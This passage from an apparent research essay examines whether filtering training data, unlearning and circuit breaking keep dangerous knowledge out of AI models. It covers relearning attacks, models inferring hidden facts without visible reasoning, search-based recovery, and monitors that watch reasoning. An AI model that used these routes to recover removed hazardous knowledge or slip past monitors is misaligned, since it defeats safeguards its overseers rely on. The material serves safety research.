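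The filter kept the knowledge out of the weights unusually well. It remained effective after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. The filtered models also did no worse on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tested what happened when a prompt contained the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave a model only the question, while the open-book version also gave it the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

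This is clear evidence that a model can use knowledge it doesn't store, but the task was easy. The researchers asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mostly measured reading comprehension. In his 2023 post, scasper said that retrieving information from a supplied text, or drawing conclusions that follow from it, was probably acceptable. A narrowed model should not be able to use the text for something new in the forbidden field. A harder open-book test would measure whether it can, for example by giving the model several papers and asking it to find the fault in an experiment.

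O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to redirect a model's activations when it processes harmful text. These models did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, because the adapters interfere with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better than either alone, but circuit breaking wears off quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. None of the defences withstood an attack that both trained the model on the removed subject and put information about it in the prompt.

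These models were weak by the standards of 2026. The researchers stopped scaling up once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous knowledge test. There seems to be no published open-book test of a filtered model from 2026. A newer model should use a supplied text better, since it can read more at once and reason about it for longer, so the 2025 result probably understates the problem.

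Results from AI companies also suggest that filters often leave some of the knowledge behind. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, which reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, reports that it filtered training data to limit the model's hacking ability. A forum commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* thought the results on the company's private tests looked weak.

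### Inferring what the training data left out

A model may also work out missing knowledge during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". The training text never said that City 50337 was Paris. An example might give only its distance from Sydney, about 16,900 km.

There were five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify a hidden city from one close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. They then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. It answered these questions correctly more often than the baseline, without writing out any reasoning or seeing any distances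 in the prompt.

In other experiments, models fine-tuned only on coin flips could say whether a coin was biased, and models fine-tuned on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, so it had probably made the connection during training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related finding, that a model trained to behave a certain way can sometimes say what that behaviour is.

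A developer who removes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact might therefore leave enough hints for a model to infer it. But inference was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. Each model saw thousands of examples about every hidden city, whereas the hints in ordinary training data would be few and scattered among unrelated text. The model also knew a lot about Paris already, and only had to connect a new name to it. Even so, the models were unreliable and failed to learn some of the functions at all.

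Filtering may also leave useful information in models of biology, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports on a 7-billion-weight version of one such model, Evo 2, whose developers had filtered its training data. A probe of its activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a probe of ESM2, an unfiltered model. The predictions were poor, with a correlation of about 0.2, and the ESM2 version was less than a tenth of the size. The result shows that some signal survived the filter, but not how much the filter removed.

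*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) finds that facts removed by ordinary unlearning can come back through questions that require several steps, such as asking for the currency of the country where a person was born instead of asking where they were born. Attacks that recover the facts are often easy, and sometimes work better with multi-step questions than with direct ones. These leaks don't prove that the models inferred anything, because ordinary unlearning often leaves the fact in the weights.

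### Looking knowledge up and deriving it again

A model with a search tool can find the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could find the same dangerous information by searching, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing when an AI agent can read and combine hundreds of papers, since few people could do that in the same time.

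They also see a possible benefit for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could give vetted users a filtered model with access to a database of sensitive documents, and give everyone else the same model without the database. This would control access much as GRAM's sixteen configurations do, but the knowledge would be stored in documents instead of removable modules.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model still helps when the company's monitor is imperfect, because a model that has to search, read and reason leaves much more evidence than one that answers from memory. Removal would be pointless with a perfect monitor, because the company already needs a monitor that recognises dangerous requests to stop the model from looking the knowledge up, and the same monitor could stop it from answering from memory.

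A commenter on the GRAM blog post by Roland and colleagues raised a similar question, asking whether the method would remain useful once models could keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both would still be useful. They said that if a user feeds a model a great deal of virology so that it can derive instructions for a weapon, the developer of a closed model can spot this before the model answers. They also argued that removing the knowledge is never worse than leaving it in, and that an attacker would need computation to have the model read millions of tokens of virology.

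This reply is only a partial answer because it deliberately considers only the case where the knowledge is in the prompt. A model that keeps learning could store what it had derived, so the attacker would have to do the work only once instead of with every request. The developer also cannot monitor prompts once the weights are public. Removal then protects only to the extent that supplying the knowledge, deriving it or training it back in is too much work for the attacker.

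Commenters on scasper's post had discussed much the same problem in 2023. One warned that most research on unlearning tried to erase the effects of particular training examples, but a model might work out a cyberattack from individually harmless textbooks. Another replied that removing the explicit instructions could still help, because the model would have to work them out again in writing, where a monitor could see the reasoning.

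Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026), a study of unlearning in such models, counts it as a failure if a model reconstructs the forgotten information in its reasoning, even indirectly. That is the right standard if users can read the reasoning. If only the developer can read it, the reconstruction may be a useful warning. But the models that identified Paris from distances wrote no reasoning, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect.

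### Tests compared with proofs

A developer who says "the model can't do this" may mean that it failed every test, or may be making the much stronger claim that it would fail on every possible input. The developer also has to specify what the model may use, because a model that can't name a toxin from memory might find the name through a web search, or recall it again after an hour of further training.

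Tests can show that a behaviour is rare, but they can't rule it out. If a model fails every one of n randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 3/n of all questions of that kind. With 1,000 questions, the limit is 0.3%. But this limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

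A multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. When they attacked the models trained on filtered data by altering their activations, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on the other version. They suspect the attack improved the models' guessing rather than recovering knowledge of biology.

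For one kind of knowledge, it is possible to make a claim about every prompt without looking inside the model. Suppose a phone number has seven digits that nobody could work out from anything else. Let Y be those digits, θ the weights and x the prompt. If θ and x together carry no information about Y, the output can't carry any either, so

if I(θ, x; Y) = 0, then P(the answer is Y) ≤ 1/10,000,000

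A model trained without the number, or any data that depends on it, meets this condition for every prompt from someone who doesn't know the number, as long as the model can't look it up. If a model was trained on the number and then unlearned it, the developer would first have to prove that no trace remained in the weights, which a relearning test can't do. The guarantee doesn't cover skills or most science, because a model can derive much of them from its other knowledge.

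For skills, a proof would have to use the network's internal workings. This is easy for the two-neuron network described earlier, which calculates

output = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 2)

The output is positive whenever x is between 0 and 4. Suppose a developer wants to rule out positive outputs and deletes the first neuron. This leaves −2·max(0, x − 2), which can never be above zero. We can prove this for every possible input from the formula, but not by testing inputs one at a time.

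Proofs become much harder as networks grow, because even a single layer can have too many patterns of neurons switched on and off to check one at a time. A shorter proof can limit each neuron separately, but these limits may be too loose to be useful. In the intact two-neuron network, if x is between 0 and 10, the first neuron's activation is at most 10 and the second's is at least 0. These limits alone allow an output as high as 10. The true maximum is 2, because once the first neuron's activation passes 2, the second switches on and cancels any further increase. Finding the tighter limit requires understanding how the neurons interact, so a better account of a model's circuits could make proofs about it shorter.

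The results for LACUNA, GRAM and GRAFT come from tests, not from proofs of this kind. Deleting a GRAM module guarantees that its weights can no longer affect the output, but it doesn't establish which behaviours the remaining weights can produce.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the behaviour it rules out. "The output is above zero" is exact, but there is no exact definition of helping someone build a weapon. Shumailov and colleagues cite work suggesting that even filters on a model's inputs and outputs have fundamental limits, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. The same paragraph of chemistry might be part of a school lesson or the last step someone needs to build a weapon, and you couldn't tell which from the text alone.
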